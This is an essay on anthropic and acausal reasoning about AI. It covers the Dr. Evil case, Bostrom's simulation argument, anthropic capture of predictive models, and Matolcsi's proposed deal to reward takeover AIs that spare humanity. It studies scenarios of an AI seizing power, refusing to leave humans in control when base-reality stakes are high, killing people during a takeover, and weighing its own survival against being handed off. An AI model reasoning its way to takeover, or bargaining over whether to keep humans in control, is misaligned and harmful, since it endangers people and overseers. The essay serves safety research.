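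In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the same approach works for predictors who simulate nobody. A predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves like one who tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The agent's chance of being the simulation is a quarter or a third, depending on how the agent divides its credence between heads and tails. CDT recommends taking one box in both cases, because the expected payoff is higher by about $249,000 or $333,000, respectively.

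They prove that such models exist, at least approximately, whenever the other side's behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy. CDT then allows the policy that looked best beforehand, or one close to it. In some discontinuous cases, no reasonable way of assigning the credences always works. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that reliably acts as it does, even a prediction that involves no simulation. This would bring CDT much closer to its rivals, but the agent would have to take seriously the possibility that it is a step in somebody else's reasoning. A CDT agent that finds this absurd will comply only if it thinks there may be a real simulation.

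### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes Dr. Evil, who plans to destroy the Earth and is safe in a battlestation on the moon that nobody can attack. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force saying that it has put a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, including as he reads the letter. If Dup acts within ten minutes as if to deactivate the station and surrender, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

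Before the letter came, Dr. Evil might have decided not to care what happened to a duplicate of himself. Elga argues that, after reading it, he should consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate, Dup, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. The real Dr. Evil therefore surrenders too, even though the Force has power only over Dup.

Elga bases this on a principle about centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked person and time, so it specifies who and when you are as well as what exists. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they differ only in who or when you are, and you couldn't tell the two situations apart from the inside. His indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. It doesn't require you to give equal credence to your ordinary life and to being a brain in a vat, because the vat belongs to a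 different possible world, which you may think very unlikely. Dr. Evil can't dismiss the possibility that he is Dup in this way, because he is certain that both of them exist.

To defend the principle, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight. Al and the duplicate wake in identical states, and Al knew the plan in advance. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about Al when he wakes:

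1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, should be 10%.

Let a be his credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1a, and his credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − a). Given that one of these is true, his credence in heads is 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)), which equals 10% only if a is one half.

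Few people would dispute that the coin has a 10% chance of heads or that it is irrelevant to who Al is. The last claim is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with a variant in which the coin decides who wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Someone was going to wake in exactly this state either way, so waking gives Al no information about the coin, and he should still give heads a 10% chance.

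Al's memory of being Al is not enough reason for him to celebrate, because the duplicate would celebrate by the same reasoning and be wrong. Elga compares Al to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car who knows that he will wake at one, forget it, and wake again at two. When O'Leary wakes, the fact that he doesn't remember an earlier awakening gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock. Memories are normally good evidence, but they are weaker evidence when you know that someone else has the same memories and is misled by them.

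A critic could still say that the coma case assumes what it is meant to prove. If Al's memories leave him 80% confident that he is Al, the formula gives 31% for heads, and Elga's third claim is false for him. It is true only for someone who already divides his credence equally. The argument still has some force, because you can find it obvious that waking is no evidence about the coin before you have any view about duplicates. But someone who rejects the principle can consistently reject the coma case too.

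In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone who knows a coin is fair faces a risk with known odds, whereas Dr. Evil may have no basis for assigning any particular probability. Weatherson also argues that Elga's principle leads to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) denies that there is a correct credence in being Dup. If you wake without knowing the time, some physical process determined when you woke, and your credence should reflect what you know about that process. But no process placed "you" in Dr. Evil rather than in Dup. Both exist, and a description of them leaves out no physical fact that a credence could reflect. Adlam concludes that any consistent division of credence is rational, and that in practice the division only expresses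 the agent's goals. On this view, a villain who gives 1% to being Dup and a villain who surrenders are both rational. The Force would then have to know how this particular villain thinks about duplicates, since rationality alone wouldn't make him comply.

Elga was uncomfortable that Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance. He could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, that would be tortured if they surrendered. After reading the letter, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. Remembering that he built the brains wouldn't reassure him that he was the original, since the brains would remember it too. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains, and he could make millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on who could make more copies.

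A villain who follows FDT has another reason not to give in. The Force presumably made Dup because it expected the threat to work, so the villain should refuse as he would refuse a blackmailer, even if there is a 50% chance that he is Dup. But FDT gives him no reason to turn down a reward that leaves both sides better off.

### The simulation argument

Dr. Evil has a letter from people he trusts. An agent without one needs some other reason to think that it might be in a simulation, and the best known comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and argues that a technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilisation would have enough computing power to run a great many detailed simulations of people like its ancestors. At least one of the following should then be true:

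- Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running simulations of this kind.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

The argument rests on a simple fraction. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Assuming that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are in simulations is

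f_sim = f_P × f_I × N / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

Suppose that 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs N = 1 million of them. The product of these three numbers is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Because N could be far larger than a million, f_sim is close to 1 unless one of the two fractions is close to zero.

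Bostrom gets from this fraction to a credence using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are in simulations, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be x. This goes further than Elga's principle because it applies even when other people's experiences differ from yours. Bostrom compares it to learning that x% of people carry a stretch of junk DNA with no noticeable effect. Your credence that you carry it should be x%, even though nobody else has your mind. He adds that if everyone bet according to the principle, most would win.

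The argument doesn't show that we are in a simulation, because either of the other two alternatives might be true. Bostrom divided his credence roughly evenly among the three. More recently, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he assigned the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declined to give a number.

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains a form of acausal reasoning. Simulators could reward or punish the people in their simulations, perhaps by moral standards, and might be in a simulation themselves. Bostrom writes that if nobody can be sure of being in base reality, even the civilisation that is there has a reason to behave ethically. This gives everyone else a further reason, since it makes their own simulators more likely to care how they behave. But the strength of this reason depends on how much we know about what simulators want, which is very little. In the FAQ,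 Bostrom recommends things people should do anyway, such as brushing their teeth and being kind to people and animals. He thinks such considerations may still affect what a superintelligence chooses to do.

### Anthropic capture

An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation could therefore serve whoever it supposes is running it, which Bostrom calls anthropic capture. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the risk that simulators will turn the AI off would give it an incentive to cooperate with their goals, much like an off-switch that it could not stop anyone from pressing.

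An early AI with general intelligence might treat itself as a typical member of the class of such AIs, leaving humans out. If it also expected people to simulate many basic AIs in future, or thought that nobody would build a real one without simulating others first, it would have reason to think that it is probably simulated. It might reach a different answer if it included humans in the class, and there is no agreed way to choose the class.

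An AI that had taken control of a planet might also take its own importance as evidence that it was in a simulation. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests that simulators may be especially interested in influential people and simulate them more often. This would give such people an extra reason to suspect they are simulated, though he calls the reasoning murky. But the AI might come to think a simulation less likely if it saw no sign of intervention over time. How much less likely would depend on whether it expected simulators to leave signs, and Bostrom thinks simulators could easily hide these.

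*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a language model whose only aim is to predict its data, not to get anything from its simulators. A user might give it the start of a research project and ask it to predict the results a year later. If the model infers that its data come from a simulation, it may predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the simulated world. A malign AI in the future could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor and changing them as it liked. The real predictor, unable to tell whether it is in one of them, would then give its users output that the malign AI had chosen.

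This has the same structure as the Dr. Evil case, since someone with power over the copies influences an original they can't reach. But it isn't a bargain, because the predictor gains nothing and is only trying to be accurate.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model might come to suspect that it is in a simulation. It might think from the start that it probably is, perhaps because it expects a future AI to run a large number of simulations. Or its users might make it suspicious by asking it to assume something very improbable, such as a lucky result from a true random number generator, which a simulator could easily arrange. More ordinary assumptions would arouse less suspicion, but they would limit what people could use the model for. Anything users told the model to assume could also be true in a simulation, so no choice of assumptions can rule out a simulation.

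The danger can arise when a model treats the source of its data as unknown and tries to infer it, because it may then include simulations among the possibilities. A model has no reason to consider a simulated internet if it correctly represents how people collect text from the actual internet and predicts only what that process will produce.

The simulation hypothesis doesn't help a model in training, so the model might never learn to represent it. But Hubinger and colleagues worry that a very general search for explanations would find it anyway. They also consider a model that ignores simulators on principle, as one might refuse to give in to blackmail, but such a model would be more like an agent than a predictor. They conclude that developers would probably need to inspect the model's internal reasoning to be confident that it was safe. These arguments concern an idealised predictor, and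 whether trained language models reason similarly is an empirical question.

### Can the evidence support the conclusion?

Our reasons for expecting many simulations come from physics and computer science in the world we observe. If that world is a simulation, our observations may not be evidence about the computers outside it. Bostrom replies in the FAQ that one of the three alternatives is probably true either way. If we are not in a simulation, the evidence is sound and supports this conclusion. If we are in one, he takes the third alternative to be true already.

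This reply supports the claim that at least one alternative is true, but an agent deciding whether to obey possible simulators needs to know how likely it is to be in a simulation. If it is in one, the physics it observes may be a poor guide to how many simulations the outside world contains.

Counting how many AIs are simulated also doesn't always tell an AI whether it is simulated itself. An AI might work out a detailed history of the world in which it lives in base reality and later civilisations simulate millions of AIs broadly like it. In this history, the records of its conversations are lost before the simulations are made, so none of the simulated AIs remembers the same conversations. If the history is right, the AI can tell from its memories that it is the one in base reality. The simulated AIs give it no more reason to doubt this than a million simulated chess programs would.

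A defender of the simulation argument can reply that the exact conversations are irrelevant, since an AI in a simulation could just as easily have remembered them. But this reply shifts the argument from the AI's place in the history it believes to other histories, in which simulators gave one of their AIs exactly these memories. The AI must now ask how plausible those histories were before it looked at any evidence. That is a legitimate question, and it would be hard to defend a confident claim that they were not plausible at all. Still, the answer depends heavily on the AI's initial assumptions, and nobody has a good method for deciding which alternative histories deserve serious weight.

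Dr. Evil avoids this difficulty because the letter tells him that Dup matches him exactly. An AI whose developers have a complete copy of its state also avoids it. The difficulty affects later civilisations that have to reconstruct the AI from what they know about its time.

### Counting copies or weighing them

Bostrom's fraction gives every observer equal weight. It is undefined if there are infinitely many people both inside and outside simulations, as there may be in an infinite universe. In the FAQ, Bostrom suggests using densities instead. You take a sphere in base reality around the computer running your simulation, find the fraction of observations inside it that are of a given kind, and take the limit of that fraction as the sphere grows.

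It is also unclear what counts as one copy. Neal asks whether the same AI running on two computers in identical environments is two conscious beings or one. He then asks whether, if it is two, a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also produces two. If so, simulators could double the number of copies by using such a computer.

Instead of counting observers equally, some writers use a measure that can give them different weights. According to *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), what matters is what a universal method of induction would predict from your current state, not how many times something realises that state. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) replaces the simple ratio of simulated to real observers with one based on algorithmic probability, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program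 that would produce the observations.

Giving less weight to copies that take more bits to locate can greatly change how likely an agent thinks it is to be in a simulation. Picking out one copy among a million takes about 20 bits, so each copy gets roughly a millionth of the weight of a single copy, and together they weigh about as much as one. Neither side could then win by simply making more brains. If the simulation takes ten more bits to locate than the original, all million copies together get about a thousandth of the original's weight. An agent using this measure would then be almost certain that it wasn't in the simulation, whereas counting copies would make it almost certain that it was.

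The measure has problems too. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and nobody can calculate it for observers like us. The measure can also assign unequal credence to being each of two people with identical experiences in the same world, merely because one is easier to locate, which Elga's principle forbids. So simulators who want to influence an agent can't assume that running more copies will help, at least until they know how the agent weighs those copies.

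### When more is at stake in base reality

Even an agent that is nearly sure it is in a simulation might do better to act as if it weren't. Suppose an AI is 90% confident that it is in a simulation whose owners want it to leave humans in control. If it is, complying earns it 10 units of whatever it values and refusing earns it nothing. If it is in base reality, refusing lets it use the whole reachable universe, worth 1,000 units, and complying earns it nothing. Refusing then has an expected value of 100 units, compared with 9 for complying.

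| | In a simulation (0.9) | In base reality (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The AI refuses, although it thinks this is probably a mistake. At these stakes, it would comply only if its credence in being simulated were above about 99%. In general, complying is better when s × r > (1 − s) × b, where s is that credence, r is the reward for complying in a simulation and b is the benefit of refusing in base reality. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* makes the same point about a system with insatiable goals, which might disregard its simulators because it could achieve much more if they didn't exist.

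This result depends on the AI being insatiable. If it had no use for anything beyond 20 units, refusing would be worth only 0.1 × 20 = 2, and it would comply. The result also depends on how much the simulators ask for. If they wanted only 1 of the 1,000 units, complying would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 999 = 108.9, more than the 100 from refusing. The proposal that an AI should spare humanity in exchange for a few planets relies on the simulators asking for similarly little.

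It isn't obvious that base reality offers more. The AI knows how large its own world appears to be, but if that world is a simulation, the one outside could be much larger. Bostrom notes in the FAQ that physics there might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. An AI that lets enormous stakes outweigh small probabilities would therefore have to consider enormous rewards from simulators too. Its decision could then depend on guesses about worlds of which it knows nothing.

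Simulators might hope to solve the problem by running more copies, so that the AI becomes almost certain that it is one of them. This can work on an agent that cares about its own fate, as Dr. Evil does, because each additional copy is another person to reward or torture. It doesn't work as well on an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. Suppose the simulators have a total of R paperclips to give and run n copies, so that each copy earns R/n by complying, while the original would gain b by refusing. If the AI gives equal credence to being each of them, the expected gain from complying is

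n/(n + 1) × R/n − 1/(n + 1) × b = (R − b)/(n + 1).

This is positive only if R is greater than b, however many copies there are. In the earlier example, nine simulated copies would receive 10 units each, or 90 in total, while the original would give up 1,000. An AI that follows FDT makes the same comparison directly, because it chooses for all ten at once and doesn't need to know which one it is. To influence an AI like this, simulators have to give more in total than it would lose by complying in base reality, which is much easier if they ask for very little.

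## The proposed deal: spare humanity in case this is a simulation

In 2007 Rolf Nelson asked the readers of a mailing list to imagine two versions of the year 2040. In one, people have built a friendly AI. In the other, they have lost control of an AI whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do this. Nelson suggested that people promise to simulate rogue AIs like this one if they end up with the friendly AI. A real rogue AI would then have to consider that it might be one of the simulated ones, and might spare humans to be safe. Its goal requires only a limited amount of computing, so sparing them would barely hinder it.

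Nelson gave the plan a low but non-zero chance of success. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he called it a possible "last line of defense", because it could fail to deter an AI in many ways. Others later recast the plan as cooperation, in which friendly and rogue AIs simulate each other and each side gets something it wants.

David Matolcsi sets out explicit terms for the deal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A successful civilisation simulates worlds in which an unaligned AI takes over, and rewards the AIs that spare their humans. To earn the reward, an AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm humans, who can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.

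If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own world. It can use them as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it harms the humans or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it loses the planets and can expect at most a server to run on.

The AI also has to know that someone might make such an offer. Matolcsi writes that he published mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people would want to carry out the deal. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats humans, with an unknown number of further simulations outside that one.

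### Committing before finding out

An AI that conquers the universe will eventually become confident that it is in base reality, because it will seem less and less plausible that anyone would simulate so much. It would then have no causal reason to keep sparing Earth. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to bind itself early to sparing humanity, before it becomes much smarter or learns enough to tell whether an advanced civilisation is simulating it. It can conquer the rest of the universe afterwards, but it can no longer decide to harm the humans.

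The deal has to ban testing because the AI would otherwise always prefer to test first. If it could test without penalty, it would spare the humans in a simulation and take their planet in base reality. It would then get the reward whenever there was one without ever giving up a real planet, and the humans in base reality would gain nothing. If testing forfeits the reward, it is no better than refusing the deal outright, so the AI has to decide while it is still uncertain.

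Some ordinary behaviour counts as testing, such as building a successor clever enough to detect the simulation, starting to colonise space on a large scale, or running experiments that would take a great deal of computing power to simulate. Even a careful study of whether humans could have aligned their AI might break the rules, since an AI can't know how capable humans are without gathering evidence. One commenter on Matolcsi's post concluded that the AI would have to commit before gathering that evidence. Another saw no need to hurry, because superintelligences that trade acausally can take as long as they like to work out what the other side will do.

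Whether an AI needs to rewrite its code to keep the bargain depends on its decision theory. An AI that follows an updateless theory would keep the bargain even after learning that it was in base reality, because that was the best policy beforehand, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would need to rewrite its code, because its reason to comply lasts only as long as it thinks it may be in the simulation.

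The AI may find it hard to bind itself reliably, because it has to make sure its successors keep a goal it chose for them, which is its own version of the alignment problem. Matolcsi would let it take as much time as it needs, and thinks a sensible AI would want to solve this problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

### When the AI should accept

The condition for accepting is the same as for any other reward from simulators. If p is the AI's credence that it is in a simulation run by someone who will pay, R the reward for sparing humanity, and c the cost of sparing humanity in base reality, the AI should comply when

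pR > (1 − p)c.

In Matolcsi's example, the AI gives up one planet for a chance at ten. With R = 10 and c = 1, it should comply if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The deal can therefore be attractive to the AI even if it thinks it is probably in base reality.

The credence p depends on how often humanity succeeds and how many simulations it runs. Let s be the total weight, or measure, of the worlds where humanity succeeds and pays, and f the weight of the worlds where it fails. Let N be the number of simulations that each successful world runs. An AI that can't tell these situations apart and counts each copy equally has

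p = sN / (sN + f).

Substituting this into the first condition gives

sNR > fc.

The number of simulations and the payment for each now appear only as a product, NR, the total payment from each successful world. Suppose humanity succeeds in 10% of worlds and fails in 90%. With c = 1, the total payment must be more than nine planets. One simulation with a payment of ten planets is enough, and dividing those planets among a million simulations would make no difference.

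This holds for an AI whose utility is linear in planets, meaning it values each additional planet as much as the last. Soares made the same point in the comments on Matolcsi's post, saying that the number of simulations did not matter. He had at first thought that the AI would have to hand over the universe, but he agreed that asking for a single planet makes the offer worthwhile if there are enough successful worlds to supply what is offered in return.

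Matolcsi accepted that running more simulations makes no difference to an AI that reasons this way. He wanted to run them because the first AI to take over might instead just consider whether it is probably in a simulation, as many people would. Giving ten planets to each of a million AIs takes as many planets from the successful world as giving ten million to one AI, and is more likely to persuade such an AI. Several commenters noted that an AI that follows an updateless theory doesn't need to be simulated if the other side can predict it accurately. Matolcsi replied that simulating the AI may be the only way to predict it that accurately.

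### How often does humanity succeed?

Soares's main objection is that s may be extremely small compared with f. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps dividing into branches. You might give humanity a 20% chance of aligning its AI because you don't know whether the problem is easy enough for nearly all the branches that start from today to succeed or so hard that nearly all fail, not because you think 20% of them succeed.

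Soares considers a case where humanity fails, and would have succeeded only if 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, had all occurred. The successful branches would then have about 1/2⁷⁵ of the weight of the failed ones, or 1 part in 4 × 10²². In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares estimates that survivors would struggle to get even one star for the people in the failed branches in exchange for all their own matter.

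The condition sNR > fc makes this easy to check. Soares takes a star system to be about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. At his odds, each successful world would have to give up 4 × 10²² star systems to save one, which is about 4% of everything it could reach. Given how rough the estimates are, that is close to the limit of what it could offer. The Earth has only about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass. If the AI counted only the matter it gave up, saving the Earth would take about a ten-millionth of each successful world's resources, so the deal would be feasible even at Soares's odds.

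Matolcsi doesn't accept the odds. He also argues that the successful worlds need not have split off from ours recently. They could have split off 200 years ago, or they could contain a separate human civilisation so similar to ours that his proposal is evidence its people would think of something similar. He expects that many successful civilisations were unsure beforehand whether they would succeed, and so had a reason to make the same plan.

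He and another commenter then questioned whether Soares could believe in such odds and still spend his life on AI safety. A single quantum event could have prevented Soares's birth. If his absence would have made a takeover one in ten billion more likely, that event would have changed humanity's chances by trillions of times as much as 1 in 2⁷⁵. Soares replied that it makes sense to work for a good outcome even in a deterministic universe, and that he is motivated by the worlds where his work matters. He also explained that 75 marked the point at which survivors would have too little to trade for a star, and was not an estimate of humanity's position.

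The two sides' estimates turned out to be closer than they had seemed. Soares thought 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could start fifty years ago, because many of the people born since then would be different. He thought they would very likely not be enough if people could already hear an AI's factories approaching. If Earth is doomed, his best guess was that saving it would take more than 75 coincidences starting now, though he hadn't thought about this in detail.

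People in branches that split off at the last minute remember us and want to save us in particular, but almost none of those branches survive. Branches that split off long ago survive more often, but their people don't know us and have a great many other failed worlds to rescue.

### Insurance between civilisations

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, the discussion moved from branches of humanity to an insurance pool that would include aliens. A commenter named Ryan imagined three inhabited planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Their inhabitants agree that any planet that keeps control will compensate the AIs that took over the others for sparing the inhabitants there. Everyone survives unless all three planets lose control, which raises each planet's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%. If the inhabitants care a great deal about survival and the compensation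 is small, all of them should want to join.

Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour and wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. Competent civilisations could think a little longer, discover that they were in little danger, and leave the pool. He also expected failures to be strongly correlated, because a problem too hard for us would be too hard for other civilisations like ours. If the three planets in the example always failed together, the pool would save nobody.

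Ryan replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten, before he started smoking. Civilisations that follow an updateless theory would honour the agreement they would have wanted before they knew how competent they were. Soares agreed that some civilisations would give up resources to help others for this reason, but doubted that they would choose this agreement over better ones. For example, they could insure themselves against their own near-disasters, where they would know much more about the AI they had to compensate.

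Even with the argument for insurance, what survivors can get in return for a given amount they are willing to give up is still proportional to s, the weight of the worlds that succeed. One commenter therefore described the deal as a multiplier on success, with little bearing on what people should do now. Solving alignment would still be the best way to help both the worlds that succeed and those that fail.

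### The cost of delay

An AI that spares humanity may lose more from delay than from giving up the Earth's matter. Its fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes, which would kill everyone on it. If it leaves the Earth habitable, it may have to start more slowly, and some galaxies will move out of reach before its probes get to them.

Matolcsi takes the figures for this loss from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each year, the expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of what is currently reachable. Competition from aliens could increase the loss. Matolcsi argues that any expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have reached Earth by now. Matolcsi puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

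The table applies the same condition to these amounts. It shows what share of its resources each successful world would have to give up for the AI to break even, assuming that all worlds are the same size.

| What the AI loses | 1 success for 9 failures | 1 for a billion | 1 for 2⁷⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| One star system | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 4% |
| A year, without aliens | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% | More than everything |
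| A year, with aliens | 10⁻⁷ | More than everything | More than everything |

Delay makes the deal depend far more on humanity's chances of success. Matolcsi thinks people could easily raise one ten-millionth of their resources for deals like this. If the universe were divided equally among everyone now alive, the shares of 80 people would provide about a tenth of that. One ten-millionth would just cover the delay that requires the most resources if one world succeeds for every nine that fail. But if one world succeeds for every billion that fail, even the year of delay that requires fewer resources would take a fifth of everything the survivors have. In the comments, Matolcsi acknowledged that the trade becomes difficult at about those odds.

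A year's delay may be too pessimistic. The AI might build its factories on Mars, or spend the time making sure it wouldn't lose control of its probes. It might not care much about a few galaxies at the edge of its reach. But several commenters were more worried about the period just after the takeover, when somebody might build a rival while the AI is holding back for the sake of humans. Even a short delay would be a serious setback for an AI in a close race with others.

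### Paying an AI whose goals are unknown

Survivors would also have to work out what to offer the AIs in failed worlds. Some of those AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and survivors can't look into the failed worlds to find out. Soares objected that survivors would have to spread their resources over too many possible goals for any one AI to gain much.

Matolcsi replied that the problem doesn't arise in his original proposal, because the simulators can see each simulated AI's goals and reward it by advancing those goals. The AI in base reality only has to be unable to tell that it isn't in a simulation. It doesn't need to have the same goals as any of the simulated AIs.

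Viewed as a trade between worlds, the deal still works as long as survivors choose which AIs to reward at random and in the right proportions. No single world has to reward every possible AI. One commenter worried that it would, and that if specifying an AI's goals takes 100 bits, as it might, survivors would have to reward 2¹⁰⁰ different AIs. Suppose a particular AI arises in 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ of the failed worlds, and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ of the rewards in successful worlds goes to an AI like it. The two fractions cancel, and the condition is still sNR > fc.

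Soares then questioned whether survivors could simulate AIs in the right proportions. He compared their task to predicting the positions of gas particles that began in one corner of a box and have long since spread out. Inventing a plausible arrangement is easy, but picking one that would return to the corner if run backwards is hard. Similarly, survivors might mostly simulate AIs that seem plausible but almost never arise. If their guesses were spread over 2ᵏ times as many possibilities as the real AIs, each real AI would get 1/2ᵏ of the resources it should, and survivors would have to offer 2ᵏ times as much to compensate. At k = 50, they would have to offer about 10¹⁵ times as much.

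Matolcsi answered that a young AI would be no better than the simulators at telling which worlds really arise. Odd details of its surroundings would be equally surprising whether or not it was simulated, so they shouldn't change how likely it thinks a simulation is. Suppose that half of all civilisations succeed and that each successful one runs two simulations. An AI that knows only this should put its chance of being in a simulation at two thirds. Learning its creator's name or the strength of gravity wouldn't change that unless the simulators tended to get such things wrong.

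After a long argument with Soares, Matolcsi offered him a $100 bet, to be settled by judges they both trusted. Soares changed his mind while they were still drafting the terms. He accepted that an AI should take the deal if it can't distinguish the simulations from real worlds, and called his earlier argument about guessing the wrong AIs "straightforwardly incorrect". He had also realised that survivors wouldn't necessarily have to guess, because they could find a real alien civilisation in their part of the universe, hide from it, and wait for it to launch an AI.

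Soares thought this made the simulation unnecessary. Instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars for leaving one to its creators, the survivors could introduce themselves, trade one star for the creators, and give the creators a second star to live on. An AI that expected to meet such traders would have a reason to keep its creators, or at least a record of their brains. Soares therefore still thought the realistic hope was that an AI would trade us to nearby aliens, who might be kind or might want us for reasons of their own. Matolcsi welcomed the concession but also wanted to run simulations, in case an AI found that it had no friendly neighbours.

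### What the payment can buy

Matolcsi asks for very little, partly because successful worlds couldn't offer enough in return for much more. If sparing humanity meant giving up half the universe (c = half a universe), the deal would work only if successful worlds had more than half the weight of the failed ones, even if they gave away everything they had. Humans also can't make the deal worthwhile by rewarding an AI with part of what it has just given them. In an example from Soares's 2022 essay, an AI gives humans half the universe and they return 1% of the universe as a reward. The AI ends up with 51% when it could have kept everything.

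Matolcsi gives a rough price list so that an AI can see what he would reward:

- Ten planets for leaving humans alone, less a deduction in proportion to the number it kills during the takeover.
- Another ten for improvements to Earth that people there don't really object to.
- Two for permanently leaving at least some humans alive and free.
- Two if it kills everyone but runs copies of their minds in a virtual world, provided that the copies have experiences like ours.

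He doesn't think he needs to give the AI a complete account of human values. It only has to predict what would earn the reward, which is the kind of thing its training taught it to do. He says this is possible because he is asking it to leave people alone, not to build them the best possible future.

The deal wouldn't protect people during the takeover. Losing a few planets as a penalty for killing millions of people matters much less to the AI than a slightly better chance of winning the universe. Matolcsi expects that the AI might use weapons of mass destruction if that were the surest way to win, though it would have no reason to kill people who weren't in its way.

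An AI with a limited goal might offer much more. Suppose it cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival outside the simulation if it handed power to a successor that was aligned with humans but bound to protect it. If it kept power but left the humans alone, he would give it a 50% chance, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Compared with keeping power and leaving the humans alone, handing over power in a simulation would therefore raise its chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Suppose that doing so in base reality would lower its chance by one point. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, the AI should hand over power when 0.5p > 0.01(1 − p), or when p is above about 2%. In the comments, Matolcsi became less confident of this part of his plan because others could make the same AI similar offers.

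Some AIs might want things that no decent person would give them, in which case Matolcsi would try to find a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might get thirty planets instead of ten if it agreed to hunt only robot foxes that can't feel anything. If no acceptable substitute existed, the AI would have nothing to gain from sparing anyone.

An AI might also understand the argument and ignore it. Matolcsi imagines one that won't give up a planet it can see for a reward from unseen simulators. He doubts that an AI with this attitude could plan a takeover, but admits that some very politically shrewd people would never act on a simulation argument. Similarly, Nelson guessed in his 2007 blog posts that Elga, who argued that Dr. Evil should surrender, wouldn't really surrender in Dr. Evil's place. Nelson admitted that nobody could prove this guess wrong.

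### Would the survivors want to pay?

People who reach the successful future will already be safe when they have to decide whether to give ten planets to an AI so that strangers in another history can keep one. This is a bad trade if a planet full of happy people is equally valuable wherever it is. Soares adds that one large universe may be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people can do more together than apart.

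Matolcsi agrees that someone who values only the total amount of happiness should reject the deal. But he thinks most people also care about AI not killing their friends and their friends' children, and would give up a tiny share of a successful future to reduce that risk. Not everyone has to agree, because a small minority could provide all the resources needed. He finds it inconsistent to warn people that AI will kill their children and then refuse to give up a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it.

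The survivors' motives may change once they are safe. Matolcsi worries that in a million years he will no longer remember being afraid and will prefer to keep the planets. He would then be like Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine, who has already been rescued and no longer wants to pay, so he would like to bind himself now. One commenter doubted that he could, comparing his promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The commenter answered that money matters less to people as they get richer, whereas future utilitarians might value the last planet as much as the first.

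The AI doesn't need to be certain that the survivors will keep their promise. Let h be the probability that a successful world keeps it. The condition becomes hsNR > fc, so if the AI thinks that probability is 50%, the survivors only have to offer twice as much. The doubt would be serious only if almost nobody kept the promise, or if delay had already raised the required offer to nearly the most the survivors could give.

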